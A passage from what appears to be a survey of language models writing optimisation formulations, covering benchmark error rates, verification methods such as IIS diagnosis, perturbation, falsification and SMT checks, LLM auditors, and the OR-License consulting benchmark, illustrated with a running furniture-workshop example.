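Copying mistakes are easier to prevent than modelling mistakes, because the language model doesn't have to copy the data. Gao and colleagues put the numbers in a separate file and had the language model write code that reads it. On 150 problems of three kinds, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 16.7% to zero, and GPT-5-Nano's fell from 62.0% to 34.7%. When they added irrelevant text to make the prompt as long as before, the results hardly changed, so the improvement came from avoiding the copying rather than from shortening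 the prompt.

Most of the failures this removed for Claude Opus 4.6 were in transport under uncertainty, where it had got 38% of the problems wrong. For this model, at least, most of the difficulty with those problems seems to have been in handling the data, although Gao and colleagues treat the errors on them elsewhere in the paper as mainly about modelling.

However, the file in these tests was already complete, correct and clearly labelled. When GPT-5-Nano had to create it from the description, its error rate on 100 problems rose from 53% to 69%. It left out some fields and renamed others, and in one case it recorded a confidence level of 90% as 90 when the program needed 0.9. A company could avoid most of these mistakes if its figures came from a well-kept database rather than the text of an email.

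### Larger problems and extra rules

*OPT-Engine* instead makes problems larger by raising a size setting, such as the number of cities in a round trip. Each of its ten standard problem types has such a setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 either wrote a program for a solver or tried to find the answer by reasoning in text. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Problem | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
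|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip | Solver | 8.3% | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| | Text only | 41.7% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Packing a rucksack | Solver | 7.7% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| | Text only | 10.8% | 22.0% | 54.4% |
| Flow through a network | Solver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Text only | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

Without a solver, DeepSeek-V3.2 planned a round trip of four cities by listing all three possible routes and choosing the shortest. With eight cities there are 2,520 routes, so it went to the nearest unvisited city each time and then looked for improvements. This usually gives a reasonable route, but it may not be the shortest. When the model could use Python for the calculations, but not a solver, it still got 56% of the hard round trips wrong.

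With a solver, problem size made little difference except in the round-trip problems. These need constraints that prevent separate loops, and Gao and colleagues found errors in the same kind of constraint in their delivery problems. The two studies' findings on size are compatible because *OPT-Engine*'s problems are much smaller. Gao and colleagues estimate that its largest have about 40 variables.

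Size mattered less than the simple extra constraints that made accuracy fall so much in *OPT-Engine*'s other tests. One version of the round trip removed the road between two cities and required the route to use exactly one of two others. With x = 1 for a road in the route and x = 0 otherwise, this takes only two short lines:

```
x01 = 0
x12 + x23 = 1
```

Both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 did worse when they had to include these rules. They also did worse when a knapsack problem required exactly one of two items and reduced the capacity if a third was included. Sometimes the language model left out a new constraint.

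Language models are more likely to make errors when a business has unusual rules, even if the problem is small. If a workshop builds two products under three standard limits, a language model will probably formulate the problem correctly. The risk of an error is higher if the workshop also can't make desks on the day it varnishes shelves, and has fewer hours in any week when the apprentice is at college.

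### Numbers that need calculating or forecasting

Most of the problems so far came with every number in usable form. A few kinds of problem in Text2Opt-Bench were exceptions, such as location problems in which the language model had to calculate transport costs from coordinates. Liu and colleagues tested this step separately, with tasks in which the model had to calculate or forecast some of the numbers. Some tasks also included irrelevant figures that resembled the relevant ones.

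They scored each formulation as

score = max(0, 1 − |O − A| / |A|)

where O is its optimal value and A is the correct one. A program that doesn't run scores zero. Partly wrong answers can do well by this measure. If the workshop's formulation allows at most 5 shelves, its best plan is worth 1,240 instead of 1,300, and it scores 0.95. The average score is therefore higher than the share of correct answers, or at best equal to it.

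The table shows the average scores of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks built from three benchmarks.

| Task | NLP4LP | Mamo-Easy | Mamo-Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers in the text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Numbers in separate tables | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Separate tables with irrelevant data | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Some numbers need calculating | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Calculation and irrelevant data | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
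| One number needs forecasting | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Several forecasts and irrelevant data | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Moving the data into tables didn't help much here, unlike in the tests with a separate file. This is probably because the model still had to copy the numbers into a new data file in AMPL's format, and could make mistakes doing so.

Models scored much lower on problems that required calculation, though their arithmetic was often correct. Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote several false constraints when they should have added up the parts of a total. Suppose the workshop has two carpenters who work 40 hours each. If the model writes two constraints, each limiting total work to 40 hours, the solver plans 20 shelves and no desks, which earns 800. The correct plan uses the carpenters' combined 80 hours and earns 1,300.

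When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6's forecasts with the true future values, its average score over the four forecasting tasks rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. Most of the errors must therefore have come from writing the formulation or getting it to run.

These scores would probably be higher in a more familiar language than AMPL. Across all the models and methods in the study, only 51% of programs ran when the text contained all the numbers, and 23% returned exactly the right value. When some numbers needed calculating, 42% ran and 8% were right. So even among programs that ran, the share with the right value fell from about 45% to 19%, which the use of AMPL doesn't explain.

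### Scoring each part of the formulation

*Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) scores variables and constraints separately, which helps identify the part of a formulation that is wrong in a way that a single overall score doesn't. Precision is the share of generated constraints that are correct, so it falls when the model invents a constraint. Recall is the share of required constraints that the formulation contains, so it falls when the model omits one.

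Suppose the workshop's formulation includes the limits on hours and boards, leaves out the showroom minimum and adds a ceiling of 12 shelves. Two of its three constraints are right, so its precision is 2/3. It includes two of the three required constraints, so its recall is also 2/3. The solver still returns 15 desks and 10 shelves, worth 1,300.

Refai and Ahmed found a similar case in a problem about assigning aircraft. The formulation included the constraints on demand and available aircraft, but it omitted the capacity limit and the rule restricting the variables to yes-or-no values. It also added a rule against negative values. Precision was 2/3 and recall was 1/2, but the optimal value was correct. The added rule hardly seems like an error, since the missing yes-or-no rule would have excluded negative values anyway. Precision can therefore depend on how the reference formulation expresses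 a constraint.

Researchers also measure errors in the coefficients by giving the generated and reference constraints the same variable values and comparing the results. If the workshop's formulation has 3 boards per shelf instead of 2, a plan with 15 desks and 10 shelves appears to need 60 boards instead of 50.

One study tested GPT-5, LLaMA 3.1 Instruct and DeepSeek Math with six kinds of prompt, and GPT-5 did best throughout. High recall for constraints and accurate coefficients mattered most for the solver's result, while precision and the scores for variables mattered less. The lower importance of precision makes sense, because many invented constraints don't exclude the best plan. But the study used only four problems and judged the result by its value, so the ranking might differ for a company whose data change every week.

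The most effective prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared several answers or split the formulation into parts. Gao and colleagues had less success with five additions to their prompt for GPT-5-Nano on resource allocation. The model solved 49.2% of the problems with the basic prompt and between 44.4% and 50.0% with the additions, doing worst when given a worked example. Both results could be right if careful prompts make a model less likely to omit constraints but no less likely to miscopy numbers.

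### Comparing the rates

Published error rates need careful reading, because some reference answers are wrong and studies define errors differently. In *OPT-Engine*, GPT-5.1 matched only 35.5% of the reference values in OptMATH, while GPT-5 matched 90% after Chen and colleagues corrected that benchmark. The prompts also differed, but two such similar models are unlikely to differ that much in ability. The definition of an error can matter just as much. With a tolerance of 5%, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on resource allocation would fall from 10.1% to 3.6%, but the same tolerance would accept the workshop formulation that allows at most 5 shelves. Even a strict tolerance can miss errors, because dropping a constraint that isn't binding leaves the optimal value unchanged whatever the coefficients are. Gao and colleagues argue that their random coefficients make it very unlikely for a wrong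 formulation to match by chance. They checked for such matches on resource allocation and found none, but didn't run the same check on the other 11 kinds of problem.

The choice of language model makes a large difference on any of these tests. With a single prompt, o1 made fewer than half as many errors on NLP4LP as GPT-4o. Very small models can hardly do the task. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B solved an average of 2.9% of the problems across nine benchmarks, while Qwen3-4B solved 50.3%. The same model can also score very differently on different tests. Qwen3-4B matched the reference value in only 15.7% of the problems in Li and colleagues' panel, although those problems were mostly easier.

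The table gives the share of wrong results. For the calculation tasks, it gives the smallest share consistent with the average scores.

| Problems | Language models | What counts as wrong | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short word problems | Panel of 13 | Different value | 9.7% to 84.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Short word problems | Panel of 13 | Any error found by experts | 14.9% to 86.6% | Li and colleagues |
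| NLP4LP | GPT-4o | Different value | 66.8% | Udell |
| NLP4LP | o1 | Different value | 31.2% | Udell |
| IndustryOR | GPT-5.1 | Different value | 35.0% | *OPT-Engine* |
| IndustryOR, corrected | GPT-5 | Different value | 21% | Chen and colleagues |
| Hard round trips | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Different value | 20.0% | *OPT-Engine* |
| 11 kinds with data tables | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Different value | 12.4% to 13.8% | Gao and colleagues |
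| Delivery routes with time windows | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Different value | 30% to 62% | Gao and colleagues |
| Three kinds with large data tables | GPT-5 | Different value | 32% | Gao and colleagues |
| Some numbers need calculating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Different value or no result | At least 42% to 66% | Liu and colleagues |
| Large research problems | Five strong models | No feasible result | 51.3% | *FrontierOR* |

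## Checking a formulation before it is used

A business has no reference value for next week's plan, so a check has to compare at least two of the problem description, the written model, the solver code and the solver's results. The simplest checks need only a solver. More thorough ones need exact logic, another language model or some of the client's time.

### Diagnosing infeasible formulations

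When no plan meets every constraint, many solvers can find an irreducible inconsistent subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that can't all hold at once but would no longer conflict if any one were removed. Suppose the workshop's program requires 30 shelves for the showroom instead of 5. Thirty shelves need 60 boards, and the workshop has only 50. The IIS contains the showroom minimum, the limit on boards and d ≥ 0, which is included because a negative number of desks would free up boards. It doesn't contain the limit on hours, since 30 shelves take only 60 hours. In a formulation with thousands of constraints, an IIS can narrow the search for an error to a few lines.

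*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the IIS to guide repairs. The system gives the language model the names of the conflicting constraints and prompts it for a new program, up to three times. If the formulation is unbounded, ReLoop lists the variables that can grow without limit.

The researchers tested their method on RetailOpt-190, their own set of 190 stock-planning problems for retailers. A typical problem has three to five products, four to eight periods and 10 to 30 constraints that affect one another, such as shelf life, storage space and delivery times. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was prompted to write the mathematics before the code, 53.2% of its programs returned a feasible plan. Repairs based on error messages and solver status raised this to 97.4%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 3.7% to 5.8%.

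An IIS shows which constraints conflict, but not which one is mistaken. Deleting the limit on boards would also make the workshop's program feasible. Before changing anything, the analyst should compare each constraint in the IIS with the description. If they all match it, the client's requirements conflict, as in the NL4Opt hotel problem, and the client has to decide which one to relax.

### Changing a number and solving again

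A program that runs may still omit a constraint. Changing the number in the constraint and solving again can reveal the omission. The workshop's best plan is 15 desks and 10 shelves, worth 1,300. If the showroom minimum rises from 5 shelves to 12, that plan is no longer feasible, and the value should fall to 1,260. A program that still returns the old plan doesn't enforce the minimum.

Raising the minimum to 6 does not show whether the program contains the constraint, because the plan already has 10 shelves and the value stays at 1,300 either way. The change has to be large enough to rule out the current plan.

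ReLoop automates this kind of test. A language model lists the constraints and objective terms in the description, along with the number that controls each one. ReLoop then multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and other numbers by 0.01. After each change it solves the problem again and calculates

r = |z′ − z| / |z|

where z is the original optimal value and z′ is the new one. If r is below 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint or term as missing and asks the language model for a repair. If r is between 5% and 30%, it records the result but takes no action. A larger change, or an infeasible result, counts as evidence that the constraint is present.

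The workshop program that omits the showroom minimum would rightly fail this test. Multiplying the minimum by 100 would require 500 shelves, which is impossible, but the program would still return 1,300.

Even an extreme change can be too small, though. Suppose the workshop also has 100,000 screws, and each product takes four. ReLoop would cut the supply to 100, just enough for the 25 products in the plan. The value would stay at 1,300, and ReLoop would wrongly warn that the screw constraint was missing. An analyst who had looked at the plan first would set the limit to 96, so that a correct program could make at most 24 products.

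ReLoop's rule for accepting repairs can also reject a correct one. To stop the language model from damaging a working program, ReLoop rejects any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%. Suppose the program omits the limit on boards and returns 40 shelves, worth 1,600. The test would detect the omission, but the correct repair would lower the value to 1,300. Because that is a change of about 19%, ReLoop would go back to the faulty program. It would keep the warning, so a person could still make the correction.

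Lian and colleagues measured what each part of ReLoop adds. The table shows the share of correct answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | RetailOpt-190 | Mamo-Complex |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for code | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| Prompt that asks for the mathematics first | 31.1% | 73.9% |
| With repairs based on errors and solver status | 31.1% | 75.4% |
| With perturbation tests as well | 31.1% | 79.8% |

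The rise from 22.6% to 31.1% came entirely from the prompt, although the survey by Peran and colleagues credits it to the perturbation tests. The tests did help on Mamo-Complex, where they corrected 11 answers and made two correct ones wrong. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of error in the two benchmarks. On Mamo-Complex, more of the formulations are sound apart from one missing piece, which the tests can detect. On the retail problems, the language model often structured the whole problem wrongly, and a formulation with the wrong structure can still respond plausibly to every change.

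The tests also miss coefficients of the wrong size. If the workshop's program has 3 boards per shelf instead of 2, cutting the supply of boards to almost nothing still leaves no feasible plan, and ReLoop counts that as a pass.

### Tests that never reject a correct formulation

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) replaces the thresholds with rules that every correct formulation must obey. A language model first labels each number in the description with its role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. Given that role, optimisation theory determines how the optimal value must respond when the number changes.

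| Test | Change | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise the limit on hours | Earnings rise or stay the same |
| Curvature | Add hours in equal steps, allowing fractions | No step adds more than the one before |
| Crush | Cut the boards to zero | No feasible plan, because the showroom needs 5 shelves |
| Prohibitive limit | Make a desk take a million hours | The same value as a ban on desks, 1,000 |
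| Zero demand | Set every requirement to zero in a problem that minimises costs | Zero cost |
| Exchange | Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable products | The same value as before |

Suppose the program mistakenly requires at least 80 hours of work, when the workshop has at most 80 available. Raising this limit to 100 hours leaves no feasible plan, because 50 boards and a minimum of 5 shelves allow at most 90 hours of work (20 desks and 5 shelves). Extra available hours cannot make a correct formulation infeasible, so the program must be wrong.

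If the labels are right and each test's conditions hold, a correct formulation passes every test. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and in practice a correct formulation can fail the prohibitive-limit test if the costs differ by an enormous factor. Otherwise, a failed test proves there is an error and shows which number and rule are involved.

Passing the tests proves much less. Li and Hai show that these errors escape:

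- **Scaling the whole objective.** If the program doubles the earnings on both products, the best plan stays the same. This error is harmless.
- **Adding a constraint that never binds at the tested values.** An invented limit of a million desks would go unnoticed.
- **Multiplying one number by the same factor throughout.** A program might read hours as minutes, for example. Only the exchange test can detect this.

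The exchange test works only if the two products follow the same rules. Suppose the workshop has no showroom, and the program mistakenly doubles the hours for a desk. Its best plan is then 5 desks and 20 shelves, worth 1,100. When the two products' numbers are swapped, its best plan is worth 1,200. The swap is equivalent to renaming the products, so a correct formulation would give the same value both times, and the difference reveals the error. In the real workshop, only shelves have a showroom minimum, so the test doesn't apply and the error can go undetected.

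Li and Hai took 326 correct formulations of NL4Opt problems and made 6,947 faulty versions, each with a single error. They ran their tests on these first with a reference formulation, to confirm that each test's conditions held, and then without one, as a business would have to. They also tried their own version of ReLoop's threshold test. The table shows how often each method flagged a formulation.

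| Planted error | With a reference | Without a reference | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| Constraint in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Dropped constraint | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Dropped objective term | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
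| No error | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

The threshold test usually finds more errors, but it also flags more than half of the correct formulations. Its warnings could still help a person decide where to look, but automatically repairing every flagged formulation would change many correct ones.

Without a reference formulation, Li and Hai's tests found no dropped constraints. The crush test needs a guarantee that the correct formulation would become infeasible, and the suspect formulation can't provide one for a constraint it lacks. The direction test also misses the dropped constraint. It requires only that earnings don't rise when the showroom minimum rises to 12, and a program that ignores the minimum meets that requirement. The analyst's simpler test succeeds because it also compares the new plan with the new minimum.

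The promise of no false alarms also depends on correct labels. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write formulations for the NL4Opt problems, and 562 of the formulations returned the correct value. The tests flagged 155 of these. In 119 cases the formulation was right but the language model had mislabelled a number, for example by calling the cost of one unit a requirement. The other 36 formulations were wrong even though they returned the correct value. When the tests skipped numbers whose labels didn't fit their place in the formulation, they flagged only 13 of the 562, but the share of wrong answers they detected also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

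A business problem can also contain rules with no number of their own to test. In one of Li and Hai's examples, a bakery chain decides which of three depots to operate. When they deleted the rule that the Brook depot must be open before it can ship, every test still passed, but the total cost fell from 2,760 to 2,150 because the program used Brook without including the 610 cost of operating it.

### Comparing the mathematics with the code

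The tests so far run the program with different numbers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare the written model with the code directly, using a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. This is software that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. Their system, ORSMT, uses it to answer two questions about the feasible plans:

1. Does the mathematics allow any plan that the code forbids?
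2. Does the code allow any plan that the mathematics forbids?

If both answers are no, the mathematics and the code have exactly the same feasible plans. A third query checks whether they ever rank two plans differently.

Suppose the written model requires at least five shelves (s ≥ 5), but the code has `s >= 0`. Every plan that satisfies the written model also satisfies the code, but some plans satisfy only the code. The SMT solver returns one of these, such as 20 desks and no shelves. It finds the error whatever the workshop earns on a shelf, whereas comparing optimal values reveals it only when a shelf earns less than 30.

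Zhang and colleagues planted errors in formulations to test how often the optimal value stays the same despite an error. Among the errors that actually changed the problem, 53.5% of the deletions and 63.6% of the changes that allowed fractions left the optimal value the same.

They also found a mismatch between the written model and the code in an IndustryOR problem about making trucks, planes, boats and trains from wood and steel. The written model required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan was to make 89 trains and nothing else, which satisfied both constraints, so the program returned the correct value of 623, and ReLoop accepted it.

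In the main experiment, six sizes of Qwen2.5 each formulated 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks, giving 18,204 outputs.

| Result | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code match | 7,867 | 43.2% |
| Mathematics and code differ | 1,905 | 10.5% |
| No verdict | 8,432 | 46.3% |

Most of the outputs without a verdict had missing or unusable mathematics or code. About one in five outputs with a verdict had a mismatch. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) had a proven mismatch in 33.2% of its outputs, and the largest (72 billion) in 3.4%. Current models are much stronger than Qwen2.5, so they probably make this kind of mistake less often on short problems.

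ReLoop's execution check passed 1,716 of the 1,905 mismatches. Its perturbation test was conclusive for only 375 of them and flagged 324, but it also flagged 369 outputs whose mathematics and code matched. Those 369 aren't necessarily false alarms, because ReLoop tests the program against the description, and a program can match its mathematics but still omit a rule the client stated.

ORSMT can repair a mismatch between the mathematics and the code without a language model. It normally keeps the mathematics and generates new code from it by fixed rules. If the mathematics is unusable, it generates new mathematics from the code. In the full system, a language model also revises outputs that produced no numerical answer. Together, these repairs raised the match rate from 43.2% to 88.2%, and the share of outputs with both a match and a correct value from 25.2% to 40.2%.

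Fewer than half of the matching outputs therefore had the correct value, even after repair. New code that follows faulty mathematics has the same faults. In the problem with planes and boats, ORSMT can make the mathematics and the code agree by changing either inequality, and someone has to read the description to find out which was right.

ORSMT is fast enough for small formulations. With a ten-second limit, it returned a verdict on 94.6% of the problems, typically in less than a second, but on only 4 of the 14 with at least a thousand constraints. It handles only formulations that are linear or that it can convert exactly to linear form.

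### Auditing with language models

Comparing a formulation with the description takes some interpretation of ordinary prose, so several systems use language models as auditors. OptArgus, from Li and colleagues, gives one language model several roles. A "conductor" reads the description, the written model and the code, then chooses among four specialists, one each for the objective, variables, constraints and code. The conductor can have one specialist check another's finding. A fixed procedure then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings, or returns an empty report.

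Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single prompt that had the same information and the same list of error types. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Test | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 484 correct formulations | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Top finding has the right family of error | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Top finding has the right group within the family | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| Top finding has the right exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
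| F1 for detecting real faulty formulations | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The middle three rows come from 1,266 formulations with one planted error each. OptArgus usually identified the right part of the formulation, but it named the exact type of error only two times in five. That rate may understate how useful it is, because the same mistake can fit several of the 83 error types. A finding that the limit on boards is wrong would help the workshop even if it had the wrong label.

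The F1 scores come from the 6,292 formulations that experts checked by hand. About a third of these were faulty, so a detector that flagged every one would score about 0.50. The single prompt scores only slightly higher. OptArgus is clearly better, but a company couldn't rely on it alone.

A stronger language model helps a great deal. Li and Hai used DeepSeek-V4-flash to check 132 formulations with planted changes and 60 correct ones. By a majority of five votes, it detected 93.2% of the changes and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct formulations. Their mathematical tests detected only 47.7% of the changes but flagged no correct formulations. Most of the language model's apparent false alarms were about formulations that allowed fractions, as the reference formulations did. Many NL4Opt problems should require whole numbers, so some of these alarms may have been justified.

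Other systems combine auditing with repair. *Opt-Verifier* checks the structure of the formulation and then the solution, and reports about a 20% improvement over a single prompt with GPT-4o-mini. *SAC-Opt* reconstructs from the code what each part of the program requires, compares this with the original problem, and corrects only the parts that don't match. This improved average accuracy by 7.7% on seven datasets, and by 21.9% on one set of complex linear programs. *VeriSimpl* (2026) uses the solver to generate simpler questions for the language model, for example by altering a constraint.

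Repairs based on a language model's assessment can introduce errors. When Zhang and colleagues ran Opt-Verifier on their 18,204 outputs, the number of correct values rose from 4,931 to 7,070, but 511 correct answers became wrong. The share of outputs whose mathematics and code matched fell from 43.2% to 25.3%. In one case, Opt-Verifier rejected a correct plan that cost 34 and suggested an alternative whose costs added up to 37.

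The wording of the audit prompt also matters. Zhang and colleagues had a language model review 1,452 formulations in two ways. In the first, it checked the description and gave one overall judgement. In the second, it had to quote the sentence behind every constraint and list any requirement that had no constraint.

| Review | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | 11 of 576 | 9 of 876 |
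| Line by line | 410 of 576 | 373 of 876 |

The overall judgement was almost useless. The line-by-line review flagged 71% of the wrong answers but also 43% of the correct ones, so someone would have to read the objections before acting on them. Comparing a quoted sentence with a constraint is still much quicker than checking a whole formulation from scratch.

Comparing the formulation with the description can also reveal errors that appear in both the mathematical model and the code. In a problem about choosing tour packages, the description set two minimum quality requirements, but both the model and the code omitted them. The cheapest plan was therefore to choose no packages, at a cost of zero. With the requirements restored, the best plan cost 16,300.

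### Rules missing from the description

Suppose the manager never mentions the showroom. The description, the written model and the code are consistent because they all lack the minimum of 5 shelves. The solver returns 15 desks and 10 shelves without any warning. The description contains no showroom number for a perturbation test to change or for Li and Hai's tests to label. ORSMT would prove that the mathematics and the code match. A language model might infer that a furniture workshop has a showroom, but it couldn't work out the minimum of 5 shelves.

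Only someone who knows the business can supply a missing rule. If the questions asked before modelling didn't bring it out, showing that person a list of the constraints may not either, because people can read a list without noticing what is missing.

The analyst would do better to show the manager some extreme plans that the formulation allows, because the best plan includes plenty of shelves and won't help here. One way to find such a plan is to keep all the constraints but change the objective to minimising the number of shelves. The minimum is zero, so the analyst can ask the manager whether a week with no shelves would ever be acceptable. Solving the original problem with shelves earning only 25 serves the same purpose, because the best plan then has no shelves either.

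This also works for invented constraints. If the formulation has a ceiling of 12 shelves that nobody asked for, maximising the number of shelves gives 12. The manager can then say whether the workshop could make more.

### A practical checking sequence

For a small formulation, most of these checks take only a few minutes. The quickest come first, and those that need the client come after the analyst has fixed the errors that don't require the client's help.

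| Check | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|
| Run the program, and compare any conflicting constraints with the description | Crashes, contradictory numbers and missing limits that let earnings grow forever |
| Recalculate the plan's hours, boards and earnings from the description | Wrong coefficients and broken rules that affect this plan |
| Tighten each stated limit until it rules out the current plan, then solve again | Stated constraints that the program doesn't enforce |
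| Compare the mathematics and the code exactly | Rules that the code drops, adds or changes, even if they aren't binding |
| Have a second language model match every constraint to a sentence, and every requirement to a constraint | Misread, dropped or invented rules that the mathematics and the code share |
| Show the client the list of rules and a few extreme plans | Unstated constraints and wrong assumptions |
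| Repeat the earlier checks after every repair | New errors that the repair introduced |

The last check is easy to skip. Zhang and colleagues examined 256 faulty programs whose constraints all matched the written model before repair. Depending on the method, the proposed repairs introduced new differences from it in 116 to 161 of the programs.

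## Results on whole client projects

Most of the tests so far began with a description that someone had already organised. In a consulting project, the analyst also has to find out what the client wants, make sense of the data files and deliver a plan that the client can carry out. Wang and colleagues built OR-License, a benchmark of paid consulting projects, to test all of this. The projects behind its 31 tasks each took about two experts and lasted 4.7 months on average.

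The tasks include scheduling food production, blending coal, grouping warehouse orders and moving shared bicycles between stations. The smallest formulation has about 40 variables, and two have more than ten million. Experts removed identifying details from the clients' requirements and data, but kept the gaps, ambiguities and trade terms. These materials go to an agent, a language model that can read files and write and run programs. It has up to 12 hours for each task.

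### The simulated client

For each task, experts listed the facts that only the client knew. When the agent asks a question, one language model picks the relevant facts from this list. An ordinary program then checks that the client may reveal them and lets through at most three new ones. Another language model, which can't see the rest of the list, turns the approved facts into a reply. The agent can ask up to 200 questions. If it asks which algorithm to use, the client declines to advise.

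This arrangement is more reliable than simply telling a language model to play the client. Wang and colleagues asked the simulated client 119 ordinary questions five times each, and 95.5% of the replies were complete, accurate and within the rules. The figure was 64.5% for a language model that answered directly from the full problem statement. In 28.2% of its replies, that model revealed information it should have withheld or gave advice that a client couldn't give.

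### How OR-License scores a delivery

The agent has to deliver a finished plan, and hidden programs check it against the client's rules and recalculate its value. There are three scores:

- **Strict feasibility** is the share of tasks in which the plan meets every hard constraint. Some tasks have several test cases, and failing one of them fails the task.
- **Expert-relative quality** compares the plan with the solution that the client accepted in the original project. If the goal is to maximise something, quality is the agent's value divided by the expert's. If the goal is to minimise something, it is the expert's value divided by the agent's.
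- **The combined score** is the average quality over all tasks, with zero for every infeasible plan. It equals strict feasibility times the average quality of the feasible plans.

Suppose an expert had planned 14 desks and 11 shelves for the workshop, worth 1,280. An agent that plans 15 desks and 10 shelves, worth 1,300, has a quality of 1.02 and beats the expert. An agent that plans 20 desks and 5 shelves, worth 1,400, scores zero because its plan takes 90 hours, more than the workshop has.

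### Results for the eleven models

Wang and colleagues ran each language model five times on every task. All the models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which gives a model access to files and a command line.

| Language model | Feasible | Quality if feasible | Combined score | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% | $14.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% | $4.26 |
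| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4% | 82.9% | $31.07 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.7% | 99.1% | 78.0% | $9.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% | $8.24 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 74.2% | 98.2% | 72.9% | $18.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 99.4% | 69.3% | $6.24 |
| Hy4 preview | 66.5% | 100.6% | 66.9% | $24.29 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 65.2% | 99.5% | 64.8% | $49.26 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6% | 101.0% | 63.2% | $0.49 |
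| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% | $23.21 |

The models differ by 43 percentage points in feasibility but only four in quality. Their feasible plans are about as good as the experts'. None of the models matches the experts' combined score of 100%, because they all produce too many plans that break a rule.

Grok 4.6 falls 13.45 points short of the experts. Infeasible plans account for 11.61 of those points, and the lower quality of its feasible plans accounts for the other 1.84. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall comes entirely from infeasible plans, since its feasible plans are slightly better than the experts'.

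Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max had similar feasibility rates, but the variation between runs implies that Qwen3.8-Max had mixed results on 14 tasks, while Claude Opus 5 had mixed results on only three and failed five or six others every time. Running Qwen3.8-Max again would therefore help more often, provided the company could tell which of the model's plans was feasible.

The coding tool also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues repeated the test for three models with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol's feasibility rose to 92.9% and its combined score to 93.6%, the highest in the study. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also improved, from 69.3% to 78.3%, but GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 63.2% to 34.4%. Grok 4.6 wasn't tested with Codex, so its first place in the table may not mean much.

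### What the comparison with experts shows

OR-License gives good evidence that agents can often get from a client's own files to a usable plan. But the experts score 100% by definition, because their solutions are the reference. Nobody gave other experts the same brief, simulated client and 12 hours, and they might have failed some of the tasks too.

The client's acceptance shows that a solution was good enough to use, though a better one may exist. It is weaker evidence that the formulation was right, because clients often can't judge the mathematics. In a simulated case from *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), an agent suggests that some schools could go without a start time. The school principal, played by another language model, agrees without realising that this breaks the optimisation model, since every school needs a start time. A paying client would probably check the result more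 carefully, but a rule that never came up during an original project would still be missing from the reference solution and probably from the hidden checks.

Each model's average quality score covers only the tasks it completed, which may have been the easier ones. In two investment tasks, the score is the final value of the agent's portfolio divided by that of the expert's, so an agent that earned 5% where the expert earned 10% would still score 105/110, or about 95%.

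A good score on the client's data also doesn't show how well a program would handle more data. Agents listed and compared all the candidates in 12.3% of their solutions, while experts did so in 3.2%, and the number of candidates can grow very quickly as data is added. Experts more often divided a problem into smaller ones (41.9% compared with 23.2%). *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) found a related weakness in 11 language models. Most of their formulations that gave the right answer took the solver longer than an expert's formulation of the same problem.

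The simulated client is easier to deal with than most real ones. It answers at once, doesn't change its answers, and has a list of the facts the project needs, which experts worked out in advance. But it is less helpful in other ways, because it can only supply facts from that list. A real dispatcher can look at a draft route and remember that the bridge is closed on Tuesdays.

Thirty-one tasks are too few to rank the models precisely. Each task is worth 3.2 percentage points, and Grok 4.6 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only 1.5. Eight of the tasks are versions of one bicycle-sharing problem, so a model that does badly on that problem could lose a quarter of its marks.

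### When the agents ask questions

The agents could question the client at any time, but they asked between 86.7% and 98.3% of their questions, depending on the model, before writing any code to solve the problem. OR-Clarify, the benchmark with deliberately hidden facts, tests only this early stage.

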